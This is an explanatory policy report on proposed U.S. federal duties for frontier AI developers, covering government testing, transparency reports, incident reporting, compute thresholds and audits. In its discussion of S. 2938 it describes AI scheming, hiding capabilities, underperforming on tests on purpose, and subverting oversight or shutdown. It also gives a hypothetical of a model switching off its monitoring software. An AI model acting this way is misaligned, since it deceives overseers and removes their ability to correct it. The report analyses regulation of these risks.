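# Mandatory federal evaluation and incident reporting for advanced AI systems

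## What would a federal mandate add to current law?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, which policymakers call frontier models. U.S. federal law lets these companies decide whether outsiders test their models, what to tell the public about the models' dangers, and whether to report serious incidents to the government. Some states have their own reporting rules, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Three bills in Congress would make some of these practices mandatory under federal law, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

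### Three duties

Submitting a system for evaluation, publishing information about risk, and reporting incidents to an authority are separate duties, though people who argue about "AI oversight" often conflate them. A company could meet any one while neglecting the other two.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do and how it behaves, including when people or programs act as attackers and try to make it fail, which is called red-teaming. Under a duty to submit to evaluation, someone other than the developer gets access to the system and runs the tests. If the tests come before release, a bad result can still delay or change the product. Tests after release can cover the system as customers use it, connected to other software, but some remedies are no longer available by then. For example, a developer cannot recall model weights it has published (the numbers learned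 in training, which let anyone who holds them run or modify the model).

Publication doesn't require an outside tester because the developer describes the risks itself, usually in a frontier AI framework (its written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) and a report on each new model. Outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its promises, and a law can punish false statements. But readers see only what the company chose to examine and did not redact.

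Under incident reporting, an authority learns within a fixed number of hours or days that, for example, someone has stolen model weights or a model has worked around the controls meant to contain it. Testers may never have thought to look for such an event. However, the report comes only after the event, and lawmakers may decide to keep it from the public.

Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has urged lawmakers to combine testing with reports of adverse events, so that the government and the public keep learning as the technology changes. "Pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough," he said, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Incident reports alone would not be enough either, because the government would tend to learn of a dangerous ability only after the developer had noticed it or someone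 had used it.

### What federal law requires now

No federal statute imposes any of these duties on AI developers as such. The closest thing to a federal testing policy is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

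They can also decline. Under Section 3(c) of the White House order, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The order creates no duty to publish anything or report incidents. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but under existing criminal laws aimed at the intruder. A developer would not break those laws by staying silent about a serious failure it knew of in its own model.

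Even so, an analysis on Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, called the order a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted proposals it saw as slowing innovation. It is hard for outsiders to judge how large the departure is. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics, or the date when companies would begin using it. The text was still unpublished when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

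### The 2023 reporting requirement

The federal government had a compulsory reporting rule for a little under fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, the security around their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests.

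The reporting rule was narrow. It required companies to hand over test results but gave the government no right to run its own tests. The reports went to the government, not the public, and the rule set no deadline for reporting a theft or a loss of control. No publicly known model had then crossed 10^26 operations, so the main threshold applied to future models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it.

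Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the duty with only a signature because it rested on an executive order. A statutory duty would survive a change of president unless Congress repealed it. This durability is one clear thing a federal mandate would add, whatever its content.

### CAISI

The Biden administration also created a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, noted that the center's priorities also shifted toward serving as industry's main point of contact in the government. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Commerce Secretary Howard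 Lutnick said in the department's announcement.

By October 2026 the center had a third name, CAISSI, which includes the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence." The older abbreviation still appears on NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page says the center helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

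CAISI gets access to American models before release only if the companies consent. In May 2026 it announced new agreements for such access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI also depends on outside help to build its tests. Scale AI worked with it on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and tested about 30 frontier models on it. The two had announced their partnership in February 2025, about twenty months before this first benchmark came out (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

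The center is small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. It still issues general guidance, including a NIST document on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation.

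There is also some doubt about who directs the center's work. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports to the director of NIST. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps money. Either way, no statute requires developers to give the center access or the center to publish its findings.

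### The three bills

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest systems to take part. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its system.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477) would require developers that the Commerce Department designates to report certain events within seven days. The bill covers dangerous behaviors and capabilities, breaches of model weights, and near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, 2026.

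Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about risk and to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Larger companies would also have to pay for independent audits, and the very largest would have to pay for continuing assessment by a private organization that the department licenses.

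| | Submit to evaluation | Publish risk information | Report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law today | Voluntary | No duty | No duty |
| S. 2938 | Yes, by the Department of Energy | No duty | No duty |
| H.R. 9477 | No duty | No duty | Yes, within 7 days |
| H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) | By private auditors and assessors, for larger companies | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours |

The bills overlap less than their publicity suggests. Only S. 2938 would have the government itself routinely test models. It would not create a standing incident-reporting system, as Biometric Update also found. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident", with loss of control and scheming among the examples, but uses the term for events whose likelihood the testers would estimate. It does not require anyone to publish the results for a given model, although Blumenthal presented it as a way of giving the public information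 about AI. The text provides for classified testing, a formal report to each participating company, and recommendations to Congress.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering all three duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records the bill's referral to two House committees the day it was introduced. Its sponsors developed it as part of the Great American AI Act framework, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill relies on private firms, paid by the developers, to evaluate models, so a government that wanted to examine a model directly would still need an invitation or some other law.

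### How the compute threshold works

A mandate needs a rule for deciding whom it covers. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both use the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

For language models a standard approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The computer then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for those models the calculation should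 count only the parameters used, called active parameters.

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, which is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model takes 0.96 × 10^26 and falls under it. The two versions would probably have similar capabilities. Any numerical threshold produces such cases, but here the developer chooses the parameter and token counts in advance and knows exactly where the threshold is.

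Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 58 days. Much of the threshold's appeal to lawmakers is that a company knows before it starts whether a training run will cross it, and an official can check the company's claim against chips and dates without first determining what the model can do. Both bills rely on this to cover developers from the moment they start a training run.

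The FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 differ on which computing power to count. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, which adapts the model, or reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A model with 0.95 × 10^26 operations of initial training and 0.1 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning would therefore fall under the act, with a total of 1.05 × 10^26. S. 2938 refers only to the computing power used to train the system and does not say whether later stages count. This ambiguity matters more as developers put more of their effort into those stages.

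### What the threshold leaves out

Training compute is a reasonable proxy for capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* calls it useful, citing the link between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. But that link changes as researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a model could match one that had once needed 10^26 operations while using 1.25 × 10^25, too few for either bill to cover it. Biometric Update raised this objection to S. 2938 when the senators introduced it, and added that some high-risk systems might already fall below the threshold. Specialized biology models are likely examples. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for them, but neither bill does.

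Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, opens another gap. The student picks up much of the teacher's skill, but training a student with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, some 6 percent of the threshold. On a natural reading of both bills, the teacher's training compute would not count toward the student's total, because the student is a new model and not a modification of the teacher.

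A threshold on training also leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 1 trillion active parameters uses around 2 × 10^15 operations on a 1,000-token answer, and ten thousand times as many if it works on a problem for 10 million tokens. Models that reason at length, or act as agents over many steps, can solve problems that they would fail if they had to answer at once. Two companies could therefore run identical models, one with far more dangerous results, and the law would treat the models alike.

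The opposite worry is that the threshold will soon cover too many models. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, a figure extrapolated from earlier trends, and more than 200 by 2030. It has also counted existing models above the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25, and found 33 when Google's Veo 2 was a recent video model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch's count is partly guesswork, because many developers do not disclose their models' training compute and Epoch has to infer it from test scores. A federal mandate would improve on this a little. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department, which would publish a list of the companies but not a count of their models.

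Epoch concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, but could not lower it. That restriction fits poorly with the bill's instructions to aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take account of gains in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose any new definition, including one based on something other than compute, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress has not yet enacted the first definition and might be slow to enact a second.

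H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, avoids the problem by not setting a numerical threshold. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds", giving particular weight to whether a model can do, or seriously risks doing, the things that developers would have to report. An efficient or distilled model could qualify as easily as a huge one. But the department can't decide whether the law covers a model until someone has tested what the model can do, and the bill gives the department no power to require that test in advance.

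## What would mandatory government testing require?

Unlike H.R. 9477, S. 2938 would give the government the power to test AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on the bill. It would give the Department of Energy unusually deep access to AI systems but very little power to act on its findings.

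### What developers would hand over

Every developer of a system above the compute threshold would have to take part in the department's testing program and hand over, on request, the materials it needs. The U.S. Senate text lists the system's underlying code, its training data, its model weights, the software through which it runs, and detailed information about its architecture and training. The weights matter most because testers could use them to run the model on government computers, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and attack it as often as they liked without the developer watching. Testers could also check whether the training data included material on nerve agents or questions from a test.

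The bill covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system, but does not define "substantially". A firm that heavily retrained another company's open-weight model for hospital use could have the same duties as the original developer.

A developer that has not met these duties may not deploy the system. Deploying means providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, whether by selling it, offering it online or publishing the weights. Using the model inside the company does not count. A developer that refuses to take part, or deploys anyway, faces a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

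Biometric Update judged that this fine would hurt even the largest companies and would probably stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business. Whether it would deter them depends on how much the government charges. At the minimum rate, a year of noncompliance would cost $365 million, and a company earning more than $1 million a day from a new model could still profit after paying the fine. The bill sets no maximum, gives no criteria for exceeding the minimum, and does not name the body that would impose the fine.

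The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program, but the duty to participate and the ban on deployment would take effect on enactment. A company that wanted to release a model on day 30 would have to be taking part in a program that might not exist yet. The bill also doesn't exempt systems already on sale, and continuing to provide access to one probably counts as deploying it. A court probably wouldn't uphold a fine for failing to join a nonexistent program, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that gives the ban a start date.

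### What the testers would do

The program's main task would be to collect data, through standardized and classified testing, on how likely a given system is to cause or take part in an "adverse AI incident". Red teams with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers would try to break each system's safeguards. Their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (ways of wording or disguising a request so that a model ignores its safeguards) that the department expects in the real world. This standard is demanding because attackers keep inventing jailbreaks after a model's release.

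The department would also, "to the extent feasible", arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations. The bill does not define "blind", which usually means that assessors do not know whose model they are examining. This keeps them from going easy on a company they favor. Blinding may be hard to arrange, since many chatbots name their maker when asked.

The developer would then receive a formal report identifying the safety measures and the risks that the testers evaluated. The department would also draw up containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks, but only as recommendations. In *Review*, a post on a chemical facility security blog, Coyle (2025) noted that the bill provides no new funding for any of this. The department would have to pay for the staff and computers from its existing budget.

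The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data on which to base later regulation, which is largely why the program is designed more like a mandatory research study than a licensing office.

### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight that draws directly on test results. If the program opened 90 days after enactment, the department would have 270 days to obtain the models, test them and write the plan. It would then update the plan at least once a year.

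The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. It must also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need. A separate clause requires the program to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Biometric Update called this perhaps the most controversial clause in the bill. The department would only study nationalization and licensing, and Congress would have to pass another law to adopt either.

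The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics or that someone could easily modify to have them. Such AI can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and "potentially" change its own functions in ways that could "plausibly" get around human control. Those two quoted words give the department a lot of room to decide when the options are due.

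The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Developers would then have nothing to participate in, so the deployment ban would lose its practical effect. Coyle argues instead that the fines already make the program a de facto regulatory scheme, and that it would certainly grow into an active one because nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating. A fine of $1 million a day does give the demands for information the force of regulation. But an agency generally needs a grant of authority to make binding rules, not just the absence of a prohibition. The only rule that S. 2938 expressly lets the Secretary propose is a new definition of the systems it covers, and Congress would have to approve it.

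### What counts as an adverse AI incident

The definition has six parts. An adverse AI incident is one that relates to an AI system and involves any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist group abroad or anyone else hostile to the U.S. government will turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
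- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behavior
- an attempt to carry out any of these

Testers could not study all of these in the same way. A red team can check whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, but no laboratory test of a single model would show its effect on the labor market, because that effect depends on how many employers adopt the model and what they use it for. The wording is also loose, because the "and" literally requires an incident to erode civil liberties, competition and labor markets all at once, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

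A loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of seven things: behaves contrary to the "instruction or programming" of its human designers or operators; deviates from rules they set; alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization; operates beyond the scope they intended; pursues goals they did not intend; subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

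Read literally, this definition covers many ordinary errors. A bug in conventional software is usually a mistake in the code. The program does what its programmers wrote, so it arguably follows its "programming", though it may still operate beyond the scope they intended. A language model has no line of code for each behavior, so almost any failure to do as it was told fits the definition. For example, if a shop instructs its chatbot to answer only in English and it replies to a customer in Spanish, it has acted contrary to its operator's instruction.

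The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario can cover a safeguard that works. Designers train models not to help people build weapons, and the bill doesn't say whether "operators" includes ordinary users. If it does, a model that refuses a user's request for a bomb recipe meets the definition because it goes against its operator's instruction. A model that provides the recipe also meets the definition, because it breaks its designers' rules.

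A court might read the list more narrowly, because the word "otherwise" in the final item suggests that the drafters considered all seven forms harmful to humanity. Grammatically, though, the harm condition applies only to that item.

This breadth would cost companies little under the bill as written, because an incident triggers no fine, report or delay. It would make the testers' main task hard to carry out. Suppose a model disobeys an instruction once in a million requests, and its customers send 10 million requests a day. It will disobey about 10 times a day on average, and if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

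1 − (1 − 10^-6)^(10^7) ≈ 99.995 percent.

An adverse incident is then a near certainty for any popular model, so Congress learns nothing from the figure. The likelihood of rarer behavior is more useful, but it depends on the period. If the same model schemes once in a billion requests, the chance of at least one case is about 1 percent on a given day and 97 percent over a year. The bill does not specify whether "likelihood" means per request, per day or over a system's lifetime, and before release nobody knows how many requests a model will get. The testers would have to choose a few serious behaviors and a unit of measurement for themselves.

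The definition of scheming is narrower. It covers behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is scheming, but one that gives a false answer by mistake is not. An AI agent that lied to a supplier on its owner's behalf would probably fall outside the definition, because the supplier is neither a designer nor an operator.

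A low test score doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. Access to the weights would help, because testers could train the model briefly on the task and see whether its score jumped. A jump would suggest that the model already had the ability.

### No pass mark

Some press accounts present the bill as an approval scheme. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not go to consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that a developer would pay for every day it operated without "government clearance". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* said systems would be "sidelined" until their developers showed that they complied. Biometric Update referred to "pre-market approvals".

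The bill requires developers to take part in the program and hand over what the Secretary requests, but it contains no safety criteria for models to meet and no procedure for clearance or approval. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* was closer to the text in reporting that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, described it similarly.

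Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1. The department asks for the weights on March 5 and receives them on March 10, and the company starts selling the model the next day. In May the red team finds that the model gives novices working instructions for a nerve agent. On the most natural reading of the bill, the company has complied. The department would have to give the company a report on the danger and could alert Congress, but it could not use the bill to order the model off the market or fine the company for continuing to sell it.

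The sponsors' summary also goes slightly further than the bill. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, described a requirement to submit product information before deployment. Under the bill, the duty to provide information begins only when the Secretary asks for it.

The bill does not seem to require developers to wait for test results before releasing a model. A Secretary could argue that participating in the testing program includes waiting, since the bill does not define "participate". But the bill sets deadlines only for opening the program and for sending Congress a plan, not for finishing a test. If developers had to wait for results, the department could keep any model off the market indefinitely by delaying its test. The bill also directs the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements,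 which would be odd if it had already created a license.

### Secrecy, incidents and internal use

The department would hold some of the most valuable trade secrets in the industry, yet S. 2938 has no confidentiality clause. Coyle pointed out that the bill would not limit the department's ability to share the information on its own initiative or release it under the Freedom of Information Act. Existing law provides some protection. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and properly classified material, and a criminal statute prohibits federal employees from disclosing trade secrets without legal authority.

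Theft of model weights is the harder problem. If every frontier developer sent its weights to one department, a single break-in could expose them all, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them. The bill could have let testers work on the developers' premises or required the department to delete the weights after testing.

The bill also creates no duty to report actual incidents. If a developer discovered a month after release that its model had switched off the software monitoring it, the developer would not have to tell anyone. The Secretary could request records of such events as information necessary to the program, but officials would first need some reason to think one had occurred.

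*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI, argued that the bill should also require disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a system internally, because a dangerous system could cause harm without being released publicly. The post is right about the ban, which applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, but too pessimistic about information. Developers would have to answer the Secretary's requests once a training run starts, whether or not they deploy the system, so the department could ask about a model still in training. But it might not know that the model existed, because companies would not have to register or announce a run.

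### OpenAI's plan for a test before release

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed a rival design for compulsory testing in its plan for federal AI law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Two weeks later, in June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Khan's (2026) critical markup of the plan under the same title.

Under the plan, Congress would require that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how risky it would be when deployed as the developer intends. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the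 developer could release the model without penalty.

| | S. 2938 | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Department of Energy | CAISI |
| Start | Within 90 days of enactment | Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity |
| Systems covered | Above 10^26 operations of training compute | "The most capable frontier models"; no threshold given |
| Must the test come before release? | No | Yes, unless CAISI misses its deadline |
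| Can the tester block release after a bad result? | No | No |
| Are the findings public? | No duty to publish | Yes, with the developer's response |
| New versions of a model | No rule | New test above a threshold that lawmakers would set |
| Materials for testers | Code, data, weights and more, on request | No list |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount |

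OpenAI's plan is stricter than the Senate bill on timing and publicity. A company would find it awkward to release a model just after publishing a government finding that the model helps people make weapons. The bill is stronger on access and penalties, where the plan offers little detail.

Khan argued that "mandatory" testing is closer to advisory if the government cannot withhold permission. The developer would risk its reputation when it published CAISI's findings, and might face liability if its model later caused severe harm. She thought this would work for most purposes but would be weakest against catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

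She was more critical of the deadline, because it lets models through untested when the agency is busiest. Suppose, for example, that CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team 30 days, and the deadline is 60 days. The agency can finish four evaluations in time. If six companies submit models on the same day, two of the models can go on sale untested. Companies would also have some reason to submit when the queue was long.

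Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product for months, and a hostile administration could do so deliberately. Khan acknowledged the value of not putting a single government censor between a company and its release, but proposed replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, a 30-day extension would let CAISI test the last two models by day 90. This rule seems better because it limits the delay and still gets every model tested, provided that CAISI has enough money to keep the queue short.

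The starting condition may be a bigger weakness than the deadline. The duty would begin only when CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and the plan does not say who would decide that. A Congress that didn't want testing could put it off indefinitely by underfunding the center. Khan also warned that if Congress overrode state AI laws before the federal tests were ready, neither system would be working in the meantime. OpenAI's wording partly addresses this concern, because Congress would displace state laws once the federal framework is "in place", but a framework could be enacted years before anyone can run its tests.

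OpenAI asked for more in September, when its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane did not propose giving CAISI a veto. The "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" in his essay is an internal check that OpenAI applied to its Astra model before using it more widely within the company.

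### Proposals with a power to block

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, asked for a government veto in a proposal that appeared eight days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the proposal includes legal authority for the government to block or deter dangerous deployments. Khan compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft, with the government able to stop or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time, and would probably bring accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

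By October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had moved some way in that direction. She released a framework under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and third parties would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasted this with S. 3952, a bill she had co-sponsored earlier in the year, which would have the center develop only voluntary testing standards.

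Cantwell's framework would fill the most obvious gap in S. 2938, the lack of a standard to test against. The framework is not yet a bill, and an aide told Roll Call that enforcement was still open to negotiation and could include civil or criminal penalties. NIST would also have to decide which results count as a failure. According to Khan, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control and similar risks.

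## How would independent audits under the FRONTIER Act work?

Unlike S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act would leave evaluation to private assessors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency, whereas neither of the other two bills would let an official order a dangerous model off the market. However, an assessor's negative opinion would not be enough to trigger a suspension, and the standard that assessors would apply is unclear.

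### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House text sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending, and adds duties at each tier. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
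| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The bill calls a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department an independent verification organization (IVO). Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said it targets a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

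A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the spending and revenue tests. A lab that has spent $20 billion of its investors' money but sold only $40 million of services stays in the bottom tier, which requires neither a framework nor an audit, even if its models are as dangerous as any other lab's. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap. The definition of "affiliate" may create another, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it excludes a parent company that owns a lab directly.

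Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment the developer conducted under its framework. Only the upper two tiers need a framework, so a developer in the bottom tier could truthfully report that it had conducted no such assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and send Commerce the full version. A knowingly false statement in the report can cost the developer up to $1 million for each day the violation continues.

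### The audit and the assessment

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it tests for this, and how the results affect whether it releases the model or uses it internally. The framework would also have to cover the security of model weights and the company's response to incidents. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write minimum requirements.

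The company must then comply with its own framework, so breaking a promise in it violates federal law and carries the same fine of up to $1 million a day. The company can still change the promise, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. It could therefore drop a safeguard it found too slow and explain why up to a month later, provided that the rest of the framework still met Commerce's minimum.

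Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. Suppose the company commits in its framework to asking each model 100 questions about making pathogens and adding safeguards to any model that gets more than 60 right. The auditor would check whether the company asked all 100 questions, counted the correct answers honestly, and added safeguards to a model that scored 65. If so, the company would pass, even if the questions were too easy or the threshold of 60 was too high. An IVO would have to judge the questions, the threshold and the safeguards themselves. The largest companies would face both reviews.

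The auditor needs technical competence but no license. It gets access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, although the company may require it to work on the premises and forbid it to take notes. An IVO gets similar access, but the company's security rules must be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO's report must describe any material restriction on what it could examine. The bill doesn't protect employees from retaliation if they tell an auditor or IVO something the company wanted to keep quiet, which probably makes staff interviews less useful.

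The framework and the first audit would be due a year after enactment. The IVO requirement would start later, a year after Commerce first licenses an organization with room for a client. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, so even if it moved very quickly, the requirement would start about 18 months after enactment. It could start much later, because the bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, and it would never start if no applicant qualified. OpenAI's plan for CAISI testing has a similar weakness.

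### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO must judge whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. As a formula, a model passes if

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

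where B is the expected benefit, each p is the probability of a particular catastrophe, and each L is the loss it would cause.

This standard can be lax. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $8 billion a year and one serious danger, a cyberattack that would do $40 billion of damage. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the attack is below 8/40, or 20 percent a year, so a model with a one-in-six chance of causing it each year would pass. If those odds stayed the same, the chance of at least one attack within five years would be about 60 percent.

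The test also compares totals, whereas a sensible regulator would ask whether each additional safeguard is worth its cost. In the example, a $100 million safeguard that cut the risk from one in six to one in sixty would prevent $6 billion of expected losses a year. But the model passes without it, and the bill requires the IVO to recommend the corrective actions "necessary" to reach the acceptable level, so the IVO would not have to recommend this safeguard.

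With a different assumption, the same standard becomes impossibly strict. U.S. agencies commonly value a statistical life at somewhat more than $10 million in cost-benefit analyses of regulations. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million annual chance of human extinction would then count as a harm ten times as large as this model's benefits. Assessors cannot measure a probability that small. One might leave it out, reasoning that the bill counts only "foreseeable and material" risks, while another might include it and fail every model on the market.

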